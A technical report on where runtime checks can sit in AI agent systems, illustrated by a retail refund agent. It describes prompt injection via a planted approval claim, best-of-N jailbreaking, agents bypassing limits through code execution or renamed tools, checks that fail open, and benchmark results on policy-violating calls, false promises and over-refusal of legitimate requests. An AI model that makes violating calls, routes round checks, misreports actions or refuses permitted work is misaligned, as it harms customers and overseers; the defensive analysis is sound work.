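# Control points in AI agent frameworks and the governance requirements that platform architecture can enforce

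## How an AI agent acts, and what a control point is

An AI agent is a system in which a language model chooses actions one step at a time and other software carries them out. Someone gives it a task in ordinary language, such as answering a complaint or preparing a report, and the model decides along the way which actions to take, how many, and in what order. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy, 2026) calls this sequence of steps an execution path and points out that an agent may take a different path each time it gets the same task.

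That flexibility is the reason to use an agent. It also means that the agent has no fixed procedure that someone could read and approve in advance. An organisation that wants to limit what its agent does therefore needs checks that work while the agent is running. Those checks have to be built into the software around the model, and much of what they can achieve depends on where they are placed.

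### One turn of the loop

A language model on its own takes in text (or images, or sound) and returns output. Companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI sell access to their models through a model API, a service that accepts input over the network and sends back what the model produced, without carrying out any action itself. To make an agent, a developer puts a loop around the model. Usually an agent framework, which is a software library for this purpose, runs the loop. One turn goes like this:

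1. The framework assembles the context, meaning everything the model will receive: standing instructions (the system prompt), the conversation so far, and a description of each available tool with its name, its purpose and the arguments it takes.
2. The framework sends the context to the model.
3. The model returns ordinary text, or a tool call, or both. A tool call is a structured request to run a named function with given arguments.
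4. If there is a tool call, the framework reads it, runs the function and collects the result.
5. The framework adds the result to the context and goes back to step 2. The loop ends when a response contains no tool call.

The model only proposes function calls. Anthropic's *How tool use works* states, "The model never runs anything on its own," and OpenAI's *Function calling* likewise leaves the developer to execute each call and return the result. The model receives only the function's description and the returned result, not the function's code.

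When the framework refuses to run a call, the model gets a rejection message instead of a result. According to Anthropic, it then typically tries a different approach or reports that it could not go on. Blocking a call therefore starts another turn rather than stopping the agent, so any check has to work on later attempts too.

Some tools, however, run on the model provider's servers. Anthropic runs web searches, fetches web pages and executes code in its own sandbox, and the action is usually finished by the time the developer's software receives the response. The model still only proposes the action, but the developer cannot intervene before it is carried out.

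### A refund, step by step

An online retailer might use an agent for customer service. *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows*, a post from Amazon's cloud division, AWS, describes how such an agent could pay refunds above the authorised limit or look up one customer's data while serving another. Suppose the agent has three tools, which look up a customer, issue a refund and send an email. A customer writes that a 60-dollar kettle arrived broken.

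1. The framework puts the complaint into the context, next to the retailer's instructions and the three tool descriptions, and sends it all to the model.
2. The model returns a call to the look-up tool with the customer's account number. The framework queries the customer database and adds the record, including the order and its price, to the context.
3. The model returns a call to the refund tool with the order number and the amount, 60 dollars. The framework passes this to the payment system, which moves the money and sends back a confirmation.
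4. The model returns a call to the email tool with an address and a message. The mail server sends it.
5. The model returns a closing line for the chat window, with no tool call, and the loop ends.

In these steps the model did nothing but produce four pieces of output. The money moved in step 3 because the payment system acted on a request from the framework.

If the model writes that a refund is on its way but never calls the refund tool, no money moves. In one task from *An Alignment Benchmark for Enterprise Agents on Era by Eon* (2026), which uses the Era by Eon testing environment for business agents, a user asks the agent to issue a goodwill credit and confirm it to the customer. No connected tool can issue credits, so a correct reply does not confirm one. A false promise is harmful in itself, and a limit on the refund tool would not catch it. The text that reaches the customer is therefore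 also an effect and needs its own check.

Developers can also limit what the model proposes. OpenAI advises them not to have the model fill in arguments that the software already has. If the customer has picked the order from a menu, ordinary code can supply the order number, so the refund tool does not need to accept one from the model. The model then cannot get the number wrong, and nobody can manipulate it into using a different one.

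### The parties

Five parties have a hand in that refund, and they recur whenever the question is who could have stopped it.

- The model provider trains the model and serves it through the model API.
- The framework author writes the library that runs the loop.
- The platform operator, usually a cloud company such as AWS, runs an agent platform: a hosted service that supplies agents with a place to run, an identity, access to tools and logging.
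- The deployer puts the agent to use and decides which tools and data it gets. Here that is the retailer.
- The user gives the agent its task. Here that is the customer with the kettle; in an office it would more often be an employee.

One company may fill several of these roles. OpenAI offers plain access to its models, a framework that runs inside the customer's own application, and a managed service in which OpenAI runs the loop. If the retailer picks the framework, the tools, stored data and approval decisions stay on its own server, while, according to OpenAI, OpenAI's library runs the loop and calls the tools. If the retailer picks the managed service, much of that moves to OpenAI's machines.

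### Control points

A control point is a place between the model proposing an action and the action taking effect where software can observe, block, change or record the action. The refund passes through several control points. The framework can call a hook, a function that runs at a fixed moment in the loop, such as just before each tool call. Calls from the framework to the payment system can pass through a separate service called a gateway. Gateways often use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard by which agents find and call tools. The payment system can also apply its own limits.

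Where a check is placed determines which operations it can inspect and which effects it can block, according to *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026), a survey of the field. A hook in the framework can compare the refund with the conversation that led to it, but the payment system can check only the order number and amount it receives. At a lower level, *AgentBouncer* (2026) intercepts system calls, the requests a program makes to the operating system to open a file or start another program. A check there can catch harmful actions a tool takes after the framework has let it start, though a single system call shows very little about the agent's purpose.

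Controls also differ in timing. They can be preventive, deciding whether to allow an action before it takes effect, or detective, finding violations afterwards. Suppose the retailer requires a manager's approval for refunds above 100 dollars. A preventive control holds a 400-dollar refund before it reaches the payment system, while a detective control lists unapproved refunds in a report the next morning. The retailer may still recover the 400 dollars, but it cannot recall an email that disclosed one customer's address to another. For that kind of action, a detective control mostly helps prevent a repeat. However, a detective control never delays a legitimate refund, and it can use facts that emerge after the action.

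### The reference monitor

The standard test for a preventive check is much older than AI agents. In *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, Anderson (1972) described how the United States Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer, including some who could write and run their own programs. Keeping outsiders off the machine would not solve the problem, because the attacker the Air Force feared already had an account.

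The proposed answer was a reference monitor, a component that checks every attempt by a program to reach data, a device or another program against a list of what the program's user is allowed to do. Anderson required the monitor to meet three conditions.

- The check is always invoked. Security engineers now call this complete mediation: no action can take effect without passing through the check. If some program may skip it, that program becomes part of the security machinery and has to meet the other two conditions itself.
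- Nothing can tamper with the check, least of all the programs it governs.
- The check is small and simple enough for people to analyse and test it completely. Otherwise nobody can know that it works correctly in every case, or even that it always runs.

Anderson then applied the conditions to GCOS III, a commercial system of the day that ran on a Honeywell computer. The hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory, much as a reference monitor would, but this check was not always invoked because programs had to call the operating system to read or write files, and most of the operating system ran with the check suspended. If the operating system itself was counted as the monitor, it was 200,000 to 300,000 instructions long, far too big to verify, and testers had already broken into it several times.

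The idea carries over to agents because Anderson designed it for programs that nobody could trust. AWS recommends treating the model as an untrusted actor, and *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) treats the whole agent as a component that may attempt anything and places enforcement entirely outside it. In *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (2026), the monitor suspends the proposed tool call, works out what state the call would produce, and tests that state against the policy. It then either allows the call or discards it and sends the agent the reason. For the retailer, the projected state might be a monthly refund total of 460 dollars for this customer.

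A reference monitor ensures that a rule is applied, but not that the outcome is right. A 100-dollar limit would allow a 60-dollar refund for a kettle that was never broken. Anderson also assumed that the system can identify the requester with certainty, which is no longer simple when an agent acts for a customer on behalf of a retailer. Finally, a list of permitted accesses covers each access separately. Kaptein and colleagues give the example of a database read followed by an email to an outsider, where each step is harmless alone but the two together may leak data. Rules over whole execution paths need additional mechanisms. The three conditions are still useful for evaluating a control, and the following sections test each control against them.

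### Why an instruction in the prompt cannot block anything

The easiest way to impose the refund limit is to tell the model in the system prompt never to refund more than 100 dollars without a manager's approval. This helps, but the instruction is only input to the model. If the model returns a call to refund 400 dollars anyway, a framework with no other check will run it.

The sentence also sits in the same context as everything else, including whatever the customer writes. An attacker can exploit this by prompt injection, planting text that the model takes for an instruction, such as a line in the complaint stating that a manager has already approved the refund. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre calls systems built on language models "inherently confusable" and expects a residual risk that no product can remove. The news site CyberScoop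 quotes the agency's explanation that a model makes no distinction between data and instructions and only ever predicts the next token. Also, when a conversation grows too long, the framework may replace its older parts with a summary, and Anthropic warns that specific instructions from early on may be lost.

*Ring-0 by Default* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) applies Anderson's test to prompt rules and finds that they fail every criterion. The model may not follow a rule, so the rule can be bypassed. Injected text can override the rule, because both arrive through the same input. Nobody can verify the rule, because its effect depends on a neural network whose behaviour nobody can fully inspect. This argument is based on how the system is built, so it would hold even for a model that nearly always obeyed.

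An AI agent can violate a policy even when the policy is in its prompt. *AgentPolicyForge* (Shang, Du and colleagues, 2026) tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 on requests designed to produce forbidden calls with permitted tools, such as a transfer above the allowed amount. The agent made at least one violating call in 98.5% of these episodes without the policy in its prompt, and in 14.8% with it. The high rate without the policy is to be expected, because the researchers built the cases from violating calls that an agent without the policy had already made. The agent with the policy also refused about 9% of legitimate requests.

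*Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* (2026) found a smaller effect. Rules in the prompt cut violations from 286 to 122 in 300 risky cases. But the experimenters gave the agent only general rules and withheld the facts needed to apply them, which probably caused some of the remaining violations. An external check without those facts could not have applied the rules either.

Prompts are still useful. *From Alignment to Access Control* (2026) calls them "Pretty Please" requests and advises against relying on them where a hard mechanism is available, but in many cases none is. For example, a policy engine, the component that evaluates rules against a proposed action, cannot decide whether a reply to an upset customer was kind enough. A good prompt also means that the hard check has to intervene less often. But if an action must not happen whatever the model returns, other software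 has to enforce the rule. Anthropic makes the same point in the documentation for its coding agent, which describes written instruction files as "context, not enforced configuration" and directs users to a hook instead.

Moving the rule out of the prompt is necessary but, as Li and colleagues stress, not sufficient, because an external check covers only the actions that pass through it. Suppose the retailer later gives its agent a fourth tool that runs code, on a machine that also stores the password to the payment system. The agent can now write a few lines of code that issue a refund directly, without calling the refund tool or triggering the 100-dollar check.

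## What a model provider, an agent framework and a cloud platform can each see and stop

The model provider can see every refund the agent proposes but usually cannot tell whether any money moved. A framework on the retailer's server can block a proposed refund. A cloud platform that runs the agent can record each step and cut off the agent's access to other systems. Only the payment system's records show what the customer received.

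How much each party can see and stop depends on whose machines run the loop and the tools. The retailer decides this when it chooses how to build the agent.

### The refund in four arrangements

The retailer could handle the 60-dollar kettle refund in any of these ways:

- **Plain model API.** The retailer writes its own loop, sends each request to the model provider, and calls the payment system from its own code.
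- **Model API with hosted tools.** The provider's servers run some of the tools. For the refund, the payment company would offer an MCP server and the provider's machines would call it directly.
- **Framework on the retailer's machines.** A library such as OpenAI's Agents SDK runs the loop inside the retailer's application and calls the model API from there.
- **Managed agent service.** The provider or a cloud company runs the loop, stores the conversation and usually supplies the machine the agent works on.

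| | Plain model API | Model API with hosted tools | Framework on the retailer's machines | Managed agent service |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who sees the proposed call and its arguments? | Provider and retailer | Provider; retailer often only afterwards | Provider and retailer | Service operator; retailer through a stream of events |
| Who knows which customer is asking? | Retailer | Retailer | Retailer | Retailer |
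| Who sees the tool run? | Retailer | Provider, for tools on its own servers | Retailer | Operator, for tools in its own environment; retailer, for its own functions |
| Who can confirm the effect? | Retailer and payment company | Retailer and payment company | Retailer and payment company | Retailer and payment company |
| Who can block the call before it runs? | Retailer; provider only by withholding the model's response | Provider; retailer if it has required approval | Retailer; provider only by withholding the model's response | Operator; retailer through its settings and its own functions |

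Running a framework on the retailer's machines doesn't change what the model provider can see or stop, because the provider receives the same requests as it would from a hand-written loop. The framework's author doesn't see the refund either, unless the framework sends reports back. The retailer benefits because the framework has built-in places to add checks.

The provider knows which account sent a request, and that account belongs to the retailer. The customer's name and account number may well appear in the text, but the provider cannot check that the person typing is that customer.

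When the provider's machines call the payment company's MCP server, the provider sees the request and the reply. That is better evidence than the retailer's account, but it is still only a report, because the MCP server belongs to a third party.

Timing limits what the provider can block in the plain API. The kettle refund takes four requests to the model. The provider sends the refund call in its second response, and the retailer's code runs the call before sending the third request. The provider can block the refund by withholding that second response, but after sending it, the earliest action the provider can prevent is the email.

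### Monitoring and limits at the model API

Providers designed their APIs to sell access to a model and to police misuse, and the controls suit those purposes. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) compared what Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and AWS documented in May 2026. All four count the tokens (the text fragments providers use to measure usage) in each request, identify the account behind it, and limit how fast that account can send more. Anthropic's Tier 1 allowed 50 requests and 30,000 input tokens a minute, and Tier 4 allowed 4,000 requests and up to 10 million input tokens.

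At four requests per refund, a Tier 1 account could issue about twelve refunds a minute, or more if the model put several calls into one response. The limit is the same whether each refund is for $60 or $6,000.

All four companies also filter what the model produces. AWS sells a filter that customers configure, while Anthropic enforces its usage policy on its own servers and reports a refusal to the caller. OpenAI offers a free classifier that customers have to call themselves. Google lets customers set separate thresholds for hate speech, dangerous content, harassment and sexually explicit material, but a polite request to refund 400 dollars falls into none of these categories.

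Some OpenAI settings apply more directly to the refund. The developer can restrict a request to a subset of the tools, so the retailer could withhold the refund tool until its software has found the order. A strict mode guarantees that the arguments fit the format the developer has defined, which can ensure that the amount is a number but not that the customer is owed it. The retailer chooses these settings anew with each request, so they help only when the retailer takes care to use them.

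The provider's strongest measure is to terminate the account. According to Ansari, Anthropic's documented steps are to slow an account down, then suspend it, then terminate it. Suspension stops every agent that depends on the account, including those that did nothing wrong. It takes effect at the next request to the model, so a payment already under way still goes through.

Providers also keep logs, for a period that depends on the product and the contract. OpenAI's *Admin and Audit Logs API for the API Platform* describes an audit log of administrative events, such as a new user or a changed API key, which is separate from the content of requests and responses. The refund call would instead appear in the abuse-monitoring logs, which may include prompts, responses and the output of OpenAI's classifiers.

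| Service | What the company keeps by default | What it keeps under zero data retention |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, model API | Abuse-monitoring logs for up to 30 days | No customer content in those logs, with narrow exceptions |
| Anthropic, model API | Inputs and outputs for up to 30 days | Safety classifier results, and content where law or misuse requires it |
| Anthropic, Mythos-class models | Inputs and outputs for 30 days | Option not available |
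| OpenAI, Agents API | Session data until the customer deletes it; abuse-monitoring logs for 30 days | Option not available |
| Anthropic, Claude Managed Agents | Transcripts until the customer deletes them | Option not available |

The OpenAI retention periods come from OpenAI's guide to its data controls, and the Anthropic ones from Anthropic's *API and data retention* and related pages. Customers who do not want the provider to store their content can request zero data retention, which needs the provider's approval. Even then, Anthropic keeps the results of its safety classifiers. If those classifiers flag a conversation as a violation, Anthropic may keep the text for up to two years and the scores for up to seven, according to *How long do you store my organization’s data?*. In Ansari's survey, Google's abuse monitoring had a standard retention period of 90 days and a 60-day period for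 certain advanced models.

Since 9 June 2026, Anthropic has not allowed zero data retention for its most capable models, the Mythos class. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains that some attacks can be seen only across many requests. In best-of-N jailbreaking, for instance, an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a prompt, hoping one gets past the safeguards. By default, no Anthropic employee can read the stored conversations, but a small group of approved reviewers can open them through a controlled process, for example after an automated flag. The system logs each access.

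OpenAI agrees about the problem but has chosen a different remedy. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) quotes an OpenAI manager's example of someone who asks about weaknesses in a company's software in one conversation and about remote access in another. OpenAI's Private Safety Processing keeps the content on the customer's infrastructure, or at OpenAI under encryption keys the customer controls. An automated system looks for patterns across conversations and sends OpenAI a narrow safety signal instead of the text. OpenAI now lists this among its data controls but reserves the right to withdraw zero retention from a particular customer for particular models.

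Both companies are looking for attackers. Neither system would catch the 400-dollar refund, even if the retailer had written its 100-dollar limit into the system prompt, because the classifiers check for breaches of the provider's policy, not the retailer's. Wang (2026) argues more generally in *Final Authority in AI Governance* that the provider knows the model best but does not always know the contract, the other party's status or the company's chain of approval. Wang concludes that the provider should control dangerous capabilities, while the organisation that bears the consequences should have the final say over each action.

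That division suits the refund well. It works less well when the deployer is the attacker, because the organisation with the final say is then misusing the agent. In that case the provider's monitoring may be the only outside check.

### A reported result does not prove that the tool ran

With a plain API, the provider sees the model's tool call and later receives a new request containing text that the retailer's software labels as the result. Nothing in between passes through the provider's machines. OpenAI lets the developer choose the result's format, and the model interprets whatever it receives.

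The sample code in Anthropic's *Tool use with Claude* shows that the API doesn't require a tool result to come from a real lookup. A user asks about the weather in San Francisco, and the model calls a weather tool. The code returns the fixed text "15 degrees Celsius, partly cloudy", which the model uses for its answer. A comment in the Python version marks where the real lookup should go. Hard-coding the result is reasonable in a tutorial, but the provider would receive the same request if a weather service had supplied the text.

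If the retailer's software reports that it has refunded 60 dollars, the report may be correct. The software may also have reported success after the payment failed, or called a dummy payment system that a developer set up for testing and forgot to replace. A bug in the conversion from cents may have caused it to refund 6,000 dollars instead of 60. The provider and the model receive the same text in each case, and the customer then gets a message from the model that the money is on its way.

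The provider also cannot be sure what a tool does from its name, because it never sees the code behind the tool. A tool described as saving a note could delete the customer's record as well. The retailer's software can also issue refunds that no model proposed, and the provider has no record of them. If a provider published the number of refunds its models had requested, that number could be higher or lower than the number retailers paid.

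Digital signatures close part of this gap. According to Ansari, Google attaches a signature to tool calls by its Gemini 3 models, and Gemini 3 Pro rejects the next request if a required signature is missing. Anthropic similarly signs its models' reasoning. The provider can then confirm that its model produced the signed part of the conversation and that nobody changed it afterwards. However, the signatures cover only the model's proposal and don't prove the result. To prove that the refund happened, the payment company would have to sign its confirmation, and someone would have to check that signature.

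A company that sells only a model API can report what its models proposed and which accounts it suspended, but it cannot certify what its customers' agents did. Regulators should therefore be careful about what they ask of it.

### Tools on the provider's servers

When the provider runs the tool, it can see the result itself instead of relying on the customer's report. If the model writes a program to add up a retailer's refunds for the month and Anthropic runs it, Anthropic has the program, its output and the container (an isolated environment) in which it ran. Anthropic can also stop the program before it starts, but the retailer usually can't check the program first.

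A retailer that uses Anthropic's code execution or MCP connector also gives up some privacy. Anthropic keeps data from code-execution containers for up to 30 days, and neither feature is eligible for zero retention. If the retailer has negotiated zero retention for its model requests, that agreement does not cover the data it sends through these features.

OpenAI's newer *Programmatic Tool Calling* feature moves part of the agent loop onto the company's servers. The model writes a short JavaScript program that calls several tools, using loops and conditions, and OpenAI runs it. Intermediate results can stay on the servers. For example, the program might go through 200 complaints, look up each order and return only the orders that qualify for a refund.

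The retailer can still intervene in two places. Its application still runs the retailer's own functions, so a check in the refund function works as before. For tools on an MCP server, an approval setting can pause the program until the retailer approves the call. If the refund tool is on an MCP server and the retailer has not required approval, OpenAI's program can call it without pausing.

### Managed agent services

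In 2026 Anthropic, Google, AWS and OpenAI all offered services that run the whole agent loop. A single request to the service in Google's *Managed agents quickstart* sets up a sandbox (an isolated machine for the agent's programs), runs the loop and returns the result. Schmid (2026) warns in *How Gemini Managed Agents Works under the Hood* that most people mistake this for an ordinary model call. If the retailer's software only waits for the final answer, the retailer sees only one request and one reply, however many actions the agent took in between.

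When the provider runs the loop, it also takes over several control points that used to belong to the customer. OpenAI's *Introducing the Agents API* (10 September 2026) describes a service that also summarises the earlier parts of a long session automatically. The retailer no longer controls when this happens, and a summary can drop an instruction. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Managed Agents bring execution and control to AI agent workflows*, Anthropic's service also manages the agent's credentials and permissions and traces its steps from start to finish.

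The retailer still chooses the model, the instructions and the tools. According to Anthropic's *Claude Managed Agents overview*, it can also follow events as they happen, fetch the full history and interrupt a session. OpenAI has published the source code of the software that runs its loop, so developers can study how it handles tool calls, although OpenAI operates the running copy. But the session history is now the operator's record of its own software, so the retailer needs records from another source, such as its payment system, to check it independently.

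Customers can run part of the agent themselves. Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* introduces self-hosted sandboxes, which run the agent's tools on machines the customer controls or with a hosting company it chooses. The retailer can then block network connections from the sandbox and keep its own log of them, which would help against an agent that writes code to reach the payment system directly. Anthropic still runs the loop, and the conversation is still stored on the operator's servers. OpenAI's *Agents API* describes the same choice of sandbox and states that this choice does not make the service eligible for zero retention.

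The operator may not be the company that trained the model. On 28 April 2026, AWS's *Amazon Bedrock now offers OpenAI models, Codex, and Managed Agents (Limited Preview)* (2026) announced a service that runs OpenAI's models and loop software on Amazon's cloud. Each agent gets its own AWS identity with defined permissions, and both the loop and the model run inside AWS, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Managed Agents, powered by OpenAI (Preview)*. If the refund agent has no permission to read the payroll database, AWS can reject any query to it that the model proposes.

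A model developer may see less of what its customers do when they use its models through a cloud company. When customers use Anthropic's models through Amazon Bedrock, AWS processes the data, and even the prompts that Anthropic's 30-day rule covers stay in AWS. "The provider" in the table can therefore be two companies, one that knows the model and another that holds the records and can cut off the agent.

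Even a fully managed agent depends on the customer to report the result when it uses the customer's own tools. Suppose the retailer defines the refund as a custom function in OpenAI's service. When the model calls the function, the session pauses while the retailer's code makes the payment and sends back a message marking the call as a success or a failure. The retailer can still enforce its 100-dollar limit in that code, but OpenAI sees no more of the payment than it would with a plain API.

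This can go wrong even when no one is dishonest. Suppose the payment system sends the 60 dollars, but the retailer's server crashes before it saves the confirmation. OpenAI's session still shows a refund waiting for its result, and if the retailer's code runs the function again, the customer may get 120 dollars. OpenAI's *Functions* therefore advises developers to save each result under its session, turn and call identifiers, and to check what happened before repeating an action that may already have succeeded, which here means checking with the payment system.

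## Checks inside the agent framework

If the retailer runs its agent on its own server, the agent framework is the first of the retailer's software to handle a proposed refund. The framework reads the model's tool call before contacting the payment system, so a check between those steps can stop the refund.

The major frameworks all let developers add code at this point. Different companies call it a hook, a callback, a guardrail or middleware, but the mechanism is much the same. The developer registers a function for a certain moment in the loop. When the loop gets there, the framework calls the function with data about the current step and, at most of these moments, acts on what it returns.

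### Eight points in the loop

Microsoft has tried to standardise these moments in its Agent Control Specification (ACS), an open specification that comes with working software. ACS is part of the Agent Governance Toolkit, a free package of agent controls that Microsoft released on 2 April (Microsoft, 2026). Microsoft added it in early June, according to WinBuzzer's *Microsoft ACS Adds Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (2026). Microsoft's *Agent Control Specification (ACS)* lists what a check evaluates at each of eight points, and the last column of the table here applies those checks to the retailer.

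| Point | What the check evaluates | What it could catch |
|---|---|---|
| Start-up | Settings and details of the session | A test agent connected to the live payment system |
| Input | The incoming request | A complaint with a planted line stating that a manager has approved the refund |
| Before the model call | All messages, context and tool descriptions | Another customer's record on its way to the model provider |
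| After the model call | The model's response | Two refund calls for the same order in one response |
| Before the tool call | The tool's name and arguments | A refund of 400 dollars |
| After the tool call | The tool's result | A confirmation for 6,000 dollars instead of 60 |
| Output | The final reply to the user | A promise of a credit that no tool can issue |
| Shutdown | Details and a summary of the session | A refund with no confirmation email |

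The last four checks differ in what they can still prevent. The check after the tool call can stop the agent from telling the customer about the 6,000 dollars, but the money has already gone. The output check covers only the agent's final reply. The retailer's agent sends its email through a tool, so the email goes through the check before the tool call, and only the closing line in the chat window reaches the output check. If the retailer screened only final replies for other customers' addresses, it would miss any in the email.

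The 100-dollar limit belongs before the tool call. When the model proposes to refund 400 dollars, ACS works like this:

1. The host, meaning the retailer's application or the adapter that connects it to ACS, holds the call. It builds a snapshot, a structured record of the call and anything else the rules may need, such as the customer's account and earlier refunds.
2. ACS reads a manifest, a configuration file that names the policy for each point. It picks the tool's name and arguments out of the snapshot and adds what the manifest records about the tool.
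3. If the manifest asks for more evidence, ACS runs a classifier or another service and attaches the result.
4. A policy engine applies the retailer's rules and returns a verdict.
5. The host carries out the verdict.

Microsoft's *Agent Control Specification* defines five verdicts. The host may run the call (allow), run it and record a warning (warn), block it (deny), send it to someone for approval (escalate), or run it with changed content (transform). Microsoft's *Tutorial 55* demonstrates three of them with an email tool. An ordinary message is sent, a message containing a tracking token is sent with the token blacked out, and a message to an address at example.net is blocked.

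ACS keeps no memory between checks, so if the retailer wants to stop one customer from collecting 460 dollars a month in small refunds, the host has to keep a running total and include it in every snapshot. If the host supplies last week's total, ACS will still apply the rule correctly, but to an outdated number.

### How a permission setting can skip the developer's check

A framework may have several mechanisms that can approve a tool call, and then their order matters. In the Claude Agent SDK, Anthropic's framework for building agents, a tool call passes through up to six steps, which Anthropic documents in this order:

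1. **Hooks.** The developer's hooks run first and can deny the call. A hook can also return "allow", but the next two steps still apply.
2. **Deny rules.** If a deny rule matches, the framework blocks the call.
3. **Ask rules.** If an ask rule matches, the call goes straight to the callback in step 6.
4. **Permission mode.** This setting covers the whole session. The mode called bypassPermissions approves almost every call that gets this far, while the default mode passes calls on.
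5. **Allow rules.** If an allow rule matches, the framework runs the call.
6. **Callback.** A function called canUseTool, which the developer writes, decides whatever is left.

Suppose the retailer's developer puts the 100-dollar limit in canUseTool. In testing, every refund reaches the callback and the limit works. Later a colleague adds the refund tool to allowed_tools, which pre-approves it, mistakenly thinking that the agent can't use the tool otherwise. The next 400-dollar refund matches an allow rule at step 5 and goes to the payment system. The callback is still in the code, but the framework no longer runs it for refunds. Switching the session to bypassPermissions has the same effect one step earlier.

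Anthropic's documentation explicitly warns about this. The TypeScript version also prints a warning in the two most obvious cases, but the warning doesn't block anything and doesn't cover allow rules from settings files. Moving the limit into a hook that runs before each tool call fixes the problem, because the hook also runs for pre-approved calls and its denials apply even under bypassPermissions.

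An auditor who finds the limit in the retailer's source code therefore can't conclude that the limit applies. The auditor also needs to know the permission rules and the mode, and an application can change the mode during a session.

Framework updates can also change how checks run. According to an older version of Anthropic's documentation, hooks ran one after another in the order the developer listed them. Matching hooks now run in parallel, and if they disagree, a denial takes precedence. If the retailer had one hook that converted cents to dollars and a second that checked the converted amount, the second might now check the amount before it was converted.

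### What other frameworks let a check stop

| Framework | Where a developer can add checks | How a check stops a tool call |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Agent SDK | User prompts, before and after tool calls, session events | Returns a denial |
| OpenAI Agents SDK | First input, final output, before and after some tool calls | Rejects the call or ends the run |
| LangChain | Before and after the agent and each model call; around each model and tool call | Does not pass the call on |
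| Google ADK | Before and after each agent, model call and tool call | Returns its own result in place of the tool's |
| Microsoft Agent Framework | Around the agent's run, each function call and each request to the model | Does not pass the call on, or ends the run |

So all five can block a tool call. The differences that matter are in which calls reach the check, and when.

OpenAI's framework has the most gaps. Suppose the retailer splits the work between three agents: one sorts complaints, one handles refunds and one writes the reply. According to OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review*, input checks run only for the first agent and output checks only for the last, so neither covers the refund agent. Tool checks do, but only for the functions the developer has attached them to. According to OpenAI's *Guardrails*, tool checks don't apply to tools on OpenAI's servers or to the built-in tools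 for running shell commands, operating a computer and editing files. OpenAI recommends putting the check next to the tool that causes the effect.

By default, input checks in OpenAI's framework start at the same time as the agent. This saves time, but the agent may already have called a tool by the time the check finds a problem. For example, a check that needs two seconds to recognise a fraudulent complaint might finish after the agent has made the payment. The developer can have the check finish before the agent starts, but then every customer has to wait for it.

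Some control points only allow observation. The security company Arcjet notes in *How do I secure an OpenAI Agents SDK agent?* that OpenAI's event for the start of a tool call cannot block the call. From its name, a developer could easily mistake the event for a preventive control.

LangChain's *Custom middleware* describes a more flexible design, in which the developer's function wraps the tool call and can run the tool once, several times, or not at all. Retrying is useful when a database query fails, but retrying the refund tool could pay the customer twice, for instance if the first payment succeeded but the confirmation got lost. The order of the wrappers also matters, because the first one in the list encloses all the others. LangChain advises developers to place critical middleware first, but a later wrapper can still change the refund amount after the first has approved it, so the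 innermost position looks safer for a limit on the amount.

Google's ADK has callbacks for individual agents, described in Google's *Types of Callbacks*, and plugins that apply to a whole workflow. Google's *Plugins* recommends using plugins to enforce policy, and a plugin can stop a tool from running if the user lacks permission. A plugin would let the retailer set one refund rule for all three of its agents. However, codehalwell's *Callbacks and Plugins*, a third-party guide, says that when a plugin returns a result, the rest of the chain doesn't run. A logging plugin later in the chain might then never record the blocked refund.

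In Microsoft's Agent Framework, streaming is the difficulty because the customer reads the reply while the model is still producing it. Microsoft's *Agent middleware* explains that a developer can use one function for both streamed and ordinary replies, but that this function cannot intercept or change the output. It could screen the customer's complaint, but it could not remove a promise of a credit from the reply.

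### When the check itself fails

Suppose the refund check has to look up the order's price and the database is down. A check that fails open lets the refund through, while one that fails closed blocks it, so customers who are owed refunds have to wait. Failing closed is probably right for payments, but the retailer might reasonably choose to fail open for a question about delivery times.

When a hook fails before a tool call, the Claude Agent SDK may allow or block the call, depending on the kind of failure. If the hook crashes, the call continues to the remaining permission steps, where an allow rule may approve it. If the hook exceeds its time limit, ten minutes by default, the framework blocks the call, so a hook that hangs is safer than one that crashes. Developers can now set hooks to block on a crash as well, but this works only if the error reaches the framework. If a hook catches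 its own error and returns an empty result, the framework treats the call as if the hook had found no problem.

OpenAI's separate Guardrails library adds ready-made checks to its framework. If a check cannot run, the library by default reports that it found no violation, and the agent continues. OpenAI's *Quickstart* calls this "fail-safe" mode, a term that a safety engineer might take to mean the opposite. The stricter "fail-secure" mode raises an error.

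In LangChain and Microsoft's Agent Framework, the tool runs only if the wrapper passes the call on, so if the wrapper crashes before doing so, the refund isn't paid. But LangChain advises developers not to let middleware errors crash the agent. That advice is sensible for a logging function, but if a developer applies it to the refund limit by catching the error and running the tool anyway, the check fails open.

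ACS issues a denial if any error occurs in its own processing. In *Tutorial 55*, the reader deliberately breaks the manifest by pointing it to a tool name that doesn't exist, and ACS refuses the call.

This covers errors but not rules that someone forgot to write. The tutorial's sample policy allows everything by default and blocks only addresses at example.net, so an email to any other outside domain goes out without an error. Microsoft's *Agent OS Policy Engine* (2026), a draft specification for the toolkit's earlier engine, has a similar weakness. It requires the engine to deny the action if the engine crashes, but it treats a condition about a missing field as false. If the retailer's rule blocks refunds whose "amount" exceeds 100, and a programmer renames that field "total", the rule never matches. The engine then applies its default action, which is to allow the call unless the retailer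 has changed that default.

The same engine allows every action when no policies are loaded. Microsoft's *Known Limitations & Design Boundaries* describes a developer who installs the toolkit, forgets to load the policy files, and still gets a dashboard that shows the agent as "governed". For real use, Microsoft recommends a strict mode that blocks every action that no rule allows. A retailer comparing products should ask what happens when no rule matches, even if the vendor promises that its checks fail closed.

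### The three conditions again

Hooks have access to context that checks further along the path can't easily get. A hook can use the conversation as well as data in the retailer's application about the customer's login and earlier refunds.

Hooks do less well against Anderson's conditions for a reference monitor. The first condition is that the check always runs. A hook that covers all tools nearly meets it, at least for calls that the framework makes itself. But developers often apply a hook only to certain tool names. Microsoft's *Agent Governance Toolkit Threat Model* warns that registering a tool under an unexpected name bypasses rules based on names, so a second refund tool called "goodwill payment" could escape the refund limit. An agent that can run code may also be able to issue refunds without calling a refund tool.

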